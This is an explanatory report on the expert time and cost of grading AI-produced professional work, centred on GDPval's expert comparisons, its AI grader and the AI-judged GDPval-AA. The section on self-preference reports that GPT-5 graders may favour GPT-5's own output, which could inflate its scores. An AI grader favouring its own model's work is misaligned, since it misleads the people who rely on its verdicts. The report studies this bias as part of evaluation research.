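# How much expert time it takes to grade AI-produced professional and research work

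## What grading a deliverable involves and how the effort is counted

In AI evaluation, grading means judging the work an AI system has produced. For a long time that work was mostly short answers to exam-like questions. Developers and researchers now also give AI systems whole professional and research assignments, such as building a financial model, drawing a floor plan or replicating a published paper. The deliverable is the finished product that a client or employer would receive. Someone qualified usually has to examine it to judge how well the system did.

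Reported times for grading one deliverable range from about 11 minutes to tens of hours. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI on professional tasks, an expert needed 109 minutes on average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on freelance projects, reports an average of 11.4 minutes. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), where AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, a single attempt could take a human grader tens of hours. The times differ partly because the work and the grading methods differed, and partly because each project arrived at its figure in a different way.

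Training a model with reinforcement learning also depends on grading, because developers adjust the model according to the scores its output receives. *RubricReviewer* (2026) notes that developers use written criteria both to measure models and to reward them when no checkable answer exists.

### Why an answer key is often not enough

An answer key works when a correct response has one known form. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science questions, includes Olympiad questions that a program can mark by matching a number, an expression or a piece of text. Its research questions are too open for that, so each comes with a 10-point list of things a good response should contain, and seven points count as success. Even where matching is possible, it can go wrong. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes string matching as brittle when the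 format or phrasing varies.

Most professional work has no single correct form. Two analysts can write good memos on the same company with hardly a sentence in common. Besides correctness, the experts who graded for Patwardhan and colleagues often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, none of which appear in an answer key.

A program can grade software by running tests on it, but the tests can be flawed. The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the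 problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. The share across all 500 problems is presumably lower, because the audit left out those that the model solved consistently.

Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the projects to review 296 AI-written code changes as they would in real life. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have got into the project, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted). The AI agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the agents.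 The rejected changes included some that did not fix the problem and others that fixed it in a style the project would not accept.

An experiment that used AI models as graders partly explains why grading takes an expert rather than any careful reader. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the graders' consistency barely changed when they lost the detailed criteria but kept the official answer (0.888, against 0.880 with the full criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Without either, the paper argues, graders have to work out the answer themselves, so their own ability matters again. That argument rests partly on six essay questions for which no criteria existed. The AI graders gave every essay much the same mark, and only human raters could have shown whether the essays really were that similar. Still, the reasoning carries over to people. Someone grading a new deliverable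 with no official answer needs an expert's knowledge of what a good one would look like.

### Three ways to grade

In a pairwise comparison, the grader says which of two deliverables is better, or that they tie. An accountant might read a request for a cash-flow forecast, open two unlabelled spreadsheets and pick one. Usually one of the two is the reference deliverable, made by a human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues score the outcome as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's version, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The method doesn't require anyone to define quality in advance. However, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) notes that beating an expert's deliverable in such a comparison does not establish that the work is good in absolute terms, and that the expert's version may itself contain errors. Dev and colleagues add that the method is of limited use when no second deliverable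 exists or when the evaluator needs a finer scale.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which the grader marks a deliverable item by item. Suppose a rubric for a market report gives weight 3 to correct sales figures, 2 to a sound forecast and 1 to complete sources. A report with correct figures and complete sources but a poor forecast earns 4 of 6 points, or 67%. In general,

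score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion and s is the mark on it, from 0 to 1. Starace and colleagues arrange their criteria as a tree: the grader passes or fails the smallest items, and each larger item takes the weighted average of those below it. Rubrics differ greatly in length, and the grading time grows with them. The notes on patient visits that Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, studied had rubrics with a median of five criteria. The 20 rubrics in PaperBench contain 8,316 of the smallest items, or about 416 per paper.

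A holistic verdict is a single overall judgment without itemised criteria. For example, an evaluator reads a client's brief for a floor plan, looks through the AI's files and decides whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues asked their evaluators this question. They had tried rubrics first and found that a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards.

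These methods overlap in practice. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators can see the human professional's version, so their holistic verdict is also a comparison. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers judged overall whether a project could adopt an AI's code without substantial extra work, but they also looked for particular failures, including missing functions, inadequate testing and poor documentation. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) observes that instructors who grade with a rubric often also make holistic judgments and apply criteria that students never see.

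### Production time, grading time and the ratio between them

Production time is the number of hours a human expert needed, or reported needing, to do the task. Grading time is the time one grader spends reaching one verdict. The grading ratio is grading time divided by production time for the same task.

Suppose a report takes an expert 20 hours to write, and two graders each spend 2 hours judging an AI system's version of it. The grading ratio is 2/20, or 10%, per grader. If the verdict requires both grades, it takes 4 hours, or 20% of production time. Either percentage is a fair description, but a reader who sees one without its label can easily be wrong by a factor of two, or three if there are three graders. Grading ratios below are for one grader unless otherwise noted.

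Total grading hours for an evaluation of one AI system are the grading time multiplied by the number of graders, samples and tasks. Evaluators often collect several samples of the same task because AI systems give different results on different tries. If the invented project had 50 such reports and evaluators took three samples of each, grading one system would take 2 hours × 2 graders × 3 samples × 50 tasks, or 600 hours. The total can therefore be very large even when the ratio is modest.

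Production time depends on who does the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared outside contractors with a code repository's regular maintainers on the same issues, and on one issue the maintainers' familiarity with the code appears to have made them dramatically faster. The ratio of grading time to production time would be much higher using the maintainers' time than the contractors', even with no change in the grading. Production time also depends on which activities are counted. *Joules-to-GDP* splits experts' recorded time into reading the request, using the source files, doing the task and checking the result. Few projects give that breakdown, so it is often unclear whether "20 hours" includes the expert's own checking.

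### Four kinds of time figure

Some figures, including the 109 minutes in GDPval, come from software that logs when a person starts and stops. Research on paid online microtasks found such logs hard to interpret. *TurkScanner* (2019) explains that timing a task from acceptance to completion is most reliable if the worker starts at once and takes no breaks, while a method that guards against distraction in other browser tabs misses real work done there. Graders of professional deliverables may well have a spreadsheet, a drawing program and a web search open at the same time, so the same doubts apply to their logged times.

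Other figures are self-reported. The experts who contributed GDPval's tasks stated how long the work had taken, and other experts in the occupation checked those times. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have guessed too high or too low. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index also reported the hours they had spent on their own projects. METR asked its maintainers how long they spent reviewing a change and how long they would have needed to write a proper one from scratch. Having one person supply both numbers in the ratio is an advantage, although the second is an estimate of work that the person never did. *Boomerang* (2019), a study of crowdsourcing platforms, notes that workers ordinarily have no incentive to report their time and that the people who post tasks tend to underestimate how long the tasks take.

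A project can also cap grading time by instruction. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes deciding whether an AI deliverable was acceptable. They chose the limit after preliminary tests, and most evaluations finished within it. Still, a cap is partly a decision about how much scrutiny is enough, so an average measured under one may understate how long graders would have spent without it.

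The last kind is a time that someone assumes in order to estimate a cost. Starace and colleagues assume that human grading takes 12 hours at $100 an hour so they can plot its cost beside that of AI graders. The chart is useful even if nobody spent exactly 12 hours grading. Cost figures often also depend on a choice of wage. Patwardhan and colleagues used the national median wage for each occupation and concede that this probably understates what their highly experienced experts would cost.

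Mixing the four kinds can change a ratio substantially. If the expert in the invented case remembered 20 hours but had worked 30, the ratio per grader would fall from 10% to 6.7%. If the project had instead told its graders to stop after 30 minutes, the ratio could not exceed 2.5%, however hard the report was to judge. GDPval's ratio divides logged grading time by self-reported production time, so any error in the experts' memory of their hours changes the ratio. A difference of one or two percentage points between projects therefore means very little. A tenfold difference is harder to explain this way, though a strict cap could account for some of it.

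### One-off costs and the cost of each verdict

Grading time doesn't include the one-off preparation a project needs before grading starts. This preparation can take a lot of effort, and where that effort goes depends on the grading method.

A comparison with human work needs a reference deliverable, which someone must already have spent time producing. Mazeika and colleagues kept the cost down by buying existing work samples from freelancers for an average of $41 each, although the projects in the final set had originally cost an average of $632.60. The tasks also need checking. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each of their 1,320 tasks an average of five human reviews, about 6,600 in total, and required their experts to complete training and a quiz.

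Much of the effort in grading with rubrics goes into writing them. One rubric in PaperBench, with its clarification notes, took many tens of hours. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, language models drafted the rubrics, and correcting them still took about 150 hours of human effort. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) also mentions the substantial effort of instructing, motivating and supervising the people who write rubrics. Holistic verdicts need little writing, but the graders have to apply the same standard. Mazeika and colleagues made training videos and documents, and kept revising the instructions and auditing the evaluators until they agreed at least 85% of the time on a sample of projects.

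Automatic tests take almost no human time per verdict but a great deal beforehand. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, a total of 5,097 reviews to produce a set of 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in the later audit.

Time spent once, such as on writing a rubric, matters less the more often the project reuses the result. Say the rubric for the invented 20-hour report took 40 hours to write, and two graders together spend 4 hours applying it to each AI deliverable. Grading a single deliverable then takes 44 hours in total, more than twice the production time. After ten deliverables the average is 8 hours each, and it keeps falling towards 4. An AI grader removes most of those 4 hours too. Shah and colleagues had 20 clinicians write rubrics, then used an AI grader to apply them, along with a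 set of AI-written ones, to seven versions of a medical documentation system. This produced more than 216,000 scores without needing a clinician for each one. The 1,646 clinician-written rubrics were what remained of 5,797 that the project had created, so counting only the time spent on the final set would understate the clinicians' effort.

A benchmark also can't be reused indefinitely. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because every leading model it examined had been trained on at least some of the problems or their solutions. It described the approach taken by GDPval, which uses privately written tasks and trained reviewers who grade holistically, as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

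## GDPval: expert comparisons of professional work

OpenAI introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025) to track how well AI models do economically valuable work. OpenAI recorded how long experts took to make the pairwise comparisons, so grading time can be compared with production time across dozens of occupations.

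### The tasks and the graders

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations, usually five, with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges. Each has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. OpenAI has published the requests and source files for five tasks per occupation, and the experts' grades and times come from this open subset of 220 tasks.

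A GDPval task consists of a request and the deliverable that a professional made in response. About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one source file. In an example from a conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn two documents, one with instructions and one with screenshots, into a branded PDF that tells staff how to handle reservations. Anyone grading an AI's version has to read both documents, check that no step is missing, and judge whether the PDF is good enough to hand to staff.

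Graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They needed at least four years of full-time experience and had to fill in a questionnaire about their occupation. About one applicant in ten passed selection. A grader received the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing.

The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a deliverable, because the researchers removed model names from the file names but left the contents unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its name.

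### The time and cost of one review

Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a review, which is 27% of the 404 minutes (6.7 hours) professionals needed to do the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a review cost $86 and the work itself cost $361, a ratio of 24%. Both estimates use median wages that are probably too low, but this should affect the ratio less because the same wages enter both costs.

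The cost ratio is a little lower than the time ratio because an hour of production costs about $54 on average and an hour of grading about $47. The calculation uses a single wage for each occupation, so well-paid occupations must account for a larger share of production hours than of grading hours. This suggests that grading took somewhat less time relative to production in those occupations.

The 109-minute figure covers only the first time each expert graded a given task, when they still had to read the request and source files. Experts could presumably go faster when they graded the same task again with different deliverables. This may be why the paper says elsewhere that each comparison took "over an hour" on average, which suggests a figure well below 109 minutes.

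Graders also had to examine the professional's version, and perhaps several AI versions, and write down their reasons. A manager who checks a single draft has less to read, so 109 minutes may overstate the time an ordinary review takes. But the manager also has no finished professional version to show what a good answer looks like.

Pay and monitoring may also have affected how fast graders worked. Patwardhan and colleagues report in a 2026 revision of the paper that contributors earned at least $40 an hour, that staff monitored their average handling time, and that the project occasionally offered bonuses for higher output, subject to quality checks. Hourly pay gives graders little reason to hurry, but monitoring and bonuses encourage them to work faster.

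The self-reported production time is less certain than the logged grading time. The paper's summary table for the open subset gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes, which lowers the grading ratio to 19%. Patwardhan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table may draw on estimates that reviewers gave when they rated the tasks, or the 404 minutes may leave some tasks out, but these are guesses. The dollar values make the discrepancy more puzzling, because the table's average time is 41% higher than 404 minutes, yet its average value per task, $398, is only 10% higher than $361.

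Production times also vary widely within the subset. The shortest task took an expert half an hour, the median was 5 hours, a quarter of the tasks took 10 hours or more, and the longest took 100. The 27% is therefore best read as a ratio for the subset as a whole. The ratio for a typical task could be quite different, and the shortest task may well have taken longer to grade than to do. Dividing 109 minutes by the median production time gives 36%, but this compares an average with a median, because the paper gives no median grading time.

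### The hours behind one model's score

For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three samples per task and had three experts grade each sample. Over 220 tasks, that makes 3 × 3 × 220, or 1,980 comparisons. At one hour each, grading one model would take about 2,000 hours, close to a full-time working year. At 109 minutes each, it would take about 3,600 hours.

Producing all 220 reference deliverables took the professionals less time than that, about 1,480 hours at 404 minutes per task, or about 2,090 hours at the table's higher average. A single review takes at most a quarter of the time needed to produce the work, but nine comparisons per task take roughly as long as doing the task once, and perhaps considerably longer.

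At about $47 an hour, 2,000 hours of grading would cost roughly $94,000 per model. The paper compares seven models, so the main results alone may have required around 14,000 hours. Experts also graded GPT-5's work on a version of the tasks with less detailed requests, and other experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost.

These estimates treat every comparison as a separate piece of work, which may be wrong because graders could rank several deliverables together. If each session covered the professional's version and three AI versions, one reading of the request and source files would yield three comparisons, and one model's 1,980 comparisons would take 660 sessions. At 109 minutes per session, that is about 1,200 hours. The paper doesn't report how many deliverables graders usually ranked at once, so the real total could be well below 2,000 hours or above it.

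Using one grader per sample would have cut the hours by two-thirds, but experts often disagreed. When two of them graded the same sample, their agreement rate averaged 71%. This measure is 1 if they reach the same verdict, 0 if they reach opposite ones, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would average 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that expert grading is expensive, and they built a cheaper AI grader, which they do not consider a full substitute.

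### When it pays to let the model try first

The review time also matters outside evaluation, because an expert who hands a task to an AI model has to check the result. OpenAI's headline figures, which put models at about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than a human expert, leave out this checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out that they count only the model's running time and fees.

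Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens when an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the human production time and w is the model's win rate. They define the win rate as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's deliverable better than the professional's.

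GPT-5's win rate was 39%. The model worked 90 times as fast as the experts, so M is 404/90, or about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. An unaided expert needs 404 minutes, so trying GPT-5 first saves 44 minutes and is 1.12 times as fast. The same calculation in dollars makes the expert's work 1.18 times cheaper.

The gain depends on the win rate. Letting the model try first saves time only if

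M + R + (1 − w)H < H.

Taking H from both sides leaves M + R − wH < 0, so the condition is

w > (M + R)/H.

The expert spends M + R on every attempt and saves H on the share w that succeeds. For GPT-5, the break-even win rate is (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28%. If the model were instantaneous, the break-even rate would be 27%, which is the grading ratio. So a fast model's win rate has to exceed the grading ratio before the model saves the expert any time.

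GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Each attempt takes about 110 minutes of the expert's time, nearly all of it for review. One attempt in eight saves the expert 404 minutes, an average of about 50 minutes per attempt, so the expert loses about an hour per task. The results for all four OpenAI models in the analysis are below, with model times and expected times calculated from the published speeds.

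| Model | Win rate | Model time (minutes) | Expected time with one try (minutes) | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 464 | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 398 | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 373 | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 360 | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The last column assumes the expert keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough. If every attempt succeeds with probability w, the expert needs 1/w attempts on average and spends (M + R)/w in total. That is about 2.6 attempts and 291 minutes for GPT-5, and eight attempts and almost 15 hours for GPT-4o. The break-even win rate is still (M + R)/H, because (M + R)/w is less than H exactly when w is above that rate. Extra tries increase the gain when w is above the break-even rate and increase the loss when it is below.

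Because the production time is uncertain, the break-even win rate is too. With the table's average of 9.49 hours, the rate for GPT-5 falls from 28% to 20%. GPT-4o would still be below the threshold, but o4-mini, which only just reached the earlier one, would be well above it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts a catastrophic mistake the same as any other. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. They asked further experts to rate the severity of a sample of GPT-5's losses, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would do serious harm if used, such as a wrong diagnosis. In the formula, the reviewer catches every one of these mistakes and redoes the task, but in practice a reviewer will sometimes miss one. Trying GPT-5 first saves about 73 hours across 100 tasks, so a single missed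 mistake that took longer than that to fix would cancel the saving.

GDPval acknowledges a second limit, which makes the model look worse than it should. The formula includes time to review the AI's work but not the human's, although professionals normally check their own work or have a supervisor check it. If reviewing a human's deliverable also takes 109 minutes, working unaided takes 513 minutes, and trying GPT-5 first takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 513, or about 426 minutes. The speed-up then rises from 1.12 to 1.20, and the break-even win rate falls to 22%. The analysis also does not account for the possibility that the human's deliverable is unusable.

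The formula also penalizes AI deliverables that are usable but not the better of the two. The paper calls the approach "try 1 time, then fix it", but the formula assumes that the expert does the whole task from the beginning. When experts rated GPT-5's losses, the most common label was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, and in 23% the new expert thought the AI's version was better. If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work, about 18% of tasks would need redoing (29% of the 61% that GPT-5 didn't win). The expected time would drop to about 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast as working unaided. This rough figure applies only where acceptable work is good enough, but it shows how much the time saved depends on the reviewer's standard.

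Task length has the opposite effect. The models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. The published speed-ups multiply the average loss rate by the average production time, which understates the rework if the models lose mainly on long tasks. For example, if a model gets a 2-hour task right and a 12-hour task wrong, the average production time is 7 hours and the win rate is 50%. The formula then gives 3.5 hours of rework per task, but the true average is 6 hours.

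The result for repeated tries has a similar weakness. Patwardhan and colleagues think it penalises the models too much, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review later versions faster. That seems right for tasks a model can eventually do. But a model will fail some tasks every time, and each further try on those only adds another review, so a sensible expert would stop after one or two failures.

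Some of these objections suggest that the 1.12 speed-up is too high and others that it is too low, so the overall direction of any error is unclear. The break-even rule is more dependable than any particular speed-up, as long as the reviewer can tell good work from bad. The experts' agreement rate of 71% suggests that reviewers can't be assumed to do this, even when they have a professional's version for comparison.

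### Scores since 2025

The win rates in the table above are out of date. In the original paper, experts rated the deliverables of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the top model on their 2026 poster. By April 2026, the scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* were 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

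All these figures count ties as well as wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the public leaderboard has one measure that includes ties and one that excludes them. The two are easy to confuse. A tie is a success for an expert deciding whether to use an AI's draft, since the draft is as good as a professional's.

The most recent results come from GDPval-AA, a variant that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs without expert graders. OpenAI's July release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives scores on this variant but no win rate against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760, against 1,494 for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* lists the leaders on a newer version in autumn 2026 as Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,866, Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo scores, which were developed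 for chess and rank competitors by their results against one another. They can't serve as w in the formula, but they suggest that today's best models would do better against professionals than GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI still uses GDPval in its economic research. Its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) compares gains on GDPval with the growth in business use of OpenAI's most capable models. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This correlation is modest, and with only 19 departments it could plausibly be due to chance.

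At a success rate of 84.9%, reviewing becomes the largest part of the expert's time. Newer models can also take longer to run. Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.2 did GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts. A task could therefore take it up to about 37 minutes, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5. That would raise the break-even success rate to 36%, though an expert can do other things while the model runs. If GPT-5.5 is equally slow, the expected time is 37 + 109 + 0.151 × 404, or about 207 minutes, more than half of which is review. The expert would then work roughly twice as fast as without the model.

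Even an instantaneous model that never failed could make the expert at most 404/109, or 3.7, times as fast, unless the expert reviewed less thoroughly or more efficiently. Review may become slower as models improve, because many of the early flaws were obvious at a glance. For example, over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues changed its instructions. They also found that experts agreed with one another most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. A grader looking for a wrong assumption in a well-formatted spreadsheet may need more than the 109 minutes logged in 2025.

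## GDPval's AI grader and the runs made without experts

Few outside researchers can afford to repeat GDPval with experts, because scoring one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore built a faster, cheaper AI grader and made it publicly available on an OpenAI website. They call it experimental, do not consider it a full substitute for experts, and still recommend expert comparison. Many later GDPval results still come from AI graders, either OpenAI's or another organisation's.

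### How the grader works

The AI grader makes the same pairwise comparison as an expert. It is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to judge the way professionals do. It runs at high reasoning effort in an isolated computing environment, where it can open the files and run Python code. OpenAI runs it three times on each submission, because the verdict can change, and reports the average with a margin of error.

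In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues also used a GPT-5 judge for a less demanding job, choosing the best of four attempts at a task for submission. A bad choice lowers the quality of the submission but doesn't distort its evaluation.

### Agreement with experts

To test the grader, Patwardhan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on the same deliverables. Let H be the expert's score for a comparison and A the AI grader's, each 1 for an AI win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement rate is

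E[1 − |H − A|],

where E means the average over the available grades. The AI grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. With a second expert's score in place of A, the same formula gives the experts' 71% agreement with each other, or 70.8% before rounding.

Both figures behind the five-point gap depend heavily on which models are in the test. A grader who always preferred the professional's version, without opening the files, would have an A of 0 every time. Its agreement with experts would then be 1 − H, which averages to 100% minus the model's average score. If experts preferred the professional's version in nine cases out of ten, this grader would agree with them 90% of the time. The table applies the same rule to the win rates of OpenAI's models, ignoring ties.

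| Model | Win rate according to experts | Agreement of a grader who always prefers the human version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 61.0% |

The last column averages 71%, which is as high as the agreement between two experts and five points above the AI grader's 65.7%. That figure also covers three models from other companies. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so the imaginary grader would agree with experts at least 52.4% of the time on each of the three. Its agreement over all seven models would still be roughly 62% or more, allowing for a few ties. The AI grader's agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of skill. The imaginary grader would also give every model a score of zero, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee useful scores.

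Chance inflates the agreement between experts in the same way. If two experts each voted for GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time, they would agree on 78% of deliverables. If they each voted for GPT-5 at random 39% of the time, they would agree on 52%. This helps explain why both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered them less directly applicable to scores with a tie in the middle, although weighted forms of kappa can handle ordered scores.

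It would also be wrong to treat 70.8% as the most an AI grader could achieve. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison is equally hard, and each expert picks the better deliverable with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708,

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A grader that always picked the better deliverable would agree with individual experts 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, an AI grader that agrees with experts 65.7% of the time picks the better deliverable about 74% of the time. On these rough assumptions it is eight points less accurate than an expert, not five.

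For recent models, the agreement measure is biased in the opposite direction, in favor of graders that prefer the AI's work. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, so a grader that always preferred the AI's version could agree with the verdicts up to 84.9% of the time. An agreement rate from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how well the same grader would judge today's models.

### Self-preference and ungradable tasks

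The AI grader agreed with experts less when it judged the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own output, which Panickssery and colleagues documented in 2024. Low agreement on capable models alone wouldn't show self-preference, because experts also disagree more about better work. Stronger evidence is that the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it judged other companies' models. But the agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the errors, because a GPT-5 grader that rated GPT-5's work too low would reduce agreement just as much as one that rated it too high.

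Patwardhan and colleagues mark 12 of the 220 public tasks as ones the AI grader cannot grade. Some, such as one that involves finding and downloading music, need internet access, which the grader lacks. Three software tasks need programming languages other than Python. The grader also has limited ability to transcribe speech and handles other sounds poorly.

The grader lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so some of their documents display differently in the grader than on an ordinary computer. This could bias verdicts towards the AI, because OpenAI's models made their deliverables with largely the same software that the grader uses to view them. The agreement rates exclude all 12 ungradable tasks and any case in which the grader failed to return a valid score, so they describe the work it handles best.

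### The Inspect version

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, maintains a free evaluation toolkit called Inspect. The Inspect version of GDPval runs a model on the 220 public tasks and collects the files it produces. The user uploads these to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and fills in a form to have OpenAI's grader score them at no charge. Users can use their own grader instead.

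The developers tried this with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, and the AI grader gave it a score of 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. On OpenAI's official leaderboard, the same model scored 31.9% counting only wins and 34.6% counting wins and ties. If a tie counts as half a win, as in the agreement formula, the official score is about 33%. The AI grader's score was 14 points higher, more than twice its margin of error.

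GPT-5 was grading GPT-5's work, and self-preference would produce a gap in this direction. But the Inspect run also gave the model different tools from the ones OpenAI used, so it may have done better work. Experts would have to grade the same deliverables to separate the two explanations. The ungradable tasks can't account for the whole gap. The grader scored 219 tasks, apparently including most or all of the 12 that the paper excludes, but even 12 undeserved wins would add only 5.5 points.

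Three verdicts on each of 219 tasks make 657 comparisons. At an hour each, using the AI grader would save about four months of one expert's full-time work. However, three verdicts from one AI grader are worth less than three from different experts. Repetition averages out random variation in the grader's verdicts but not any constant preference, and the margin of error doesn't account for that preference.

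### Who graded OpenAI's 2026 scores

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's headline GDPval scores still measured models against professionals. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

Experts most likely graded these, since Epoch AI, which takes its GDPval figures from OpenAI's leaderboard, describes the scoring as blind comparisons by experts in the field. The percentages alone don't show whether experts did the grading, because OpenAI's AI grader also compares deliverables with a professional's and produces scores in the same form.

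The amount of expert time behind each score is also unclear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the number of judges is not stated for evaluations after the original paper. If OpenAI kept the original nine comparisons per task, each new score would again take about 2,000 hours. A single comparison per task would take only about 220 hours, but the score would be much less precise. In OpenAI's April results, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, 2.6 points below the cheaper GPT-5.5. With 220 verdicts per model, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

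OpenAI's July announcement of GPT-5.6 relied instead on GDPval-AA, whose scores come from AI judges.

### GDPval-AA

For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis used the 220 public tasks and replaced the experts with AI judges. All the models use the same tools, including web search and code execution. A judge then compares two models' deliverables for the same task without knowing which model made which. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version. Brand and Burnham note that this version included no human deliverables, so it couldn't give an absolute rate of wins and ties against professionals.

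Artificial Analysis (2026) changed this in June with version 2, which had a rotating panel of judges and a scale on which human performance equals 1,000. GPT-5.5 scored 1,531. If the scale follows the usual Elo convention, the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings and a tie counts as half a win. A lead of 531 points then implies that GPT-5.5 would score about 95.5% against professionals. OpenAI's own figure was 84.9%, even with ties counted as full wins.

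This comparison is the closest thing to a public check of GDPval-AA against experts, and it suggests that the AI judges rate models more highly than experts do. The check is rough because GPT-5.5 used different tools in the two evaluations, and because ratings based mostly on comparing models with each other may not predict very well how they compare with people.

The current version, 2.1, no longer sets its scale by human performance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a DeepSeek model now has a fixed rating of 1,600 and all other ratings are relative to it. One model from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 judges each comparison, and Gemini judges every task with audio or video files. The judge receives the request, the source files and both submissions, with documents converted into text and images. The first comparisons cover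 a broad mix of opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results give more information about which model should rank higher.

Version 2.1 also allows for mistakes by the judges through a statistical method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, if p is the probability that deliverable A is better and η is the judge's reliability, the judge picks A with probability

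ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

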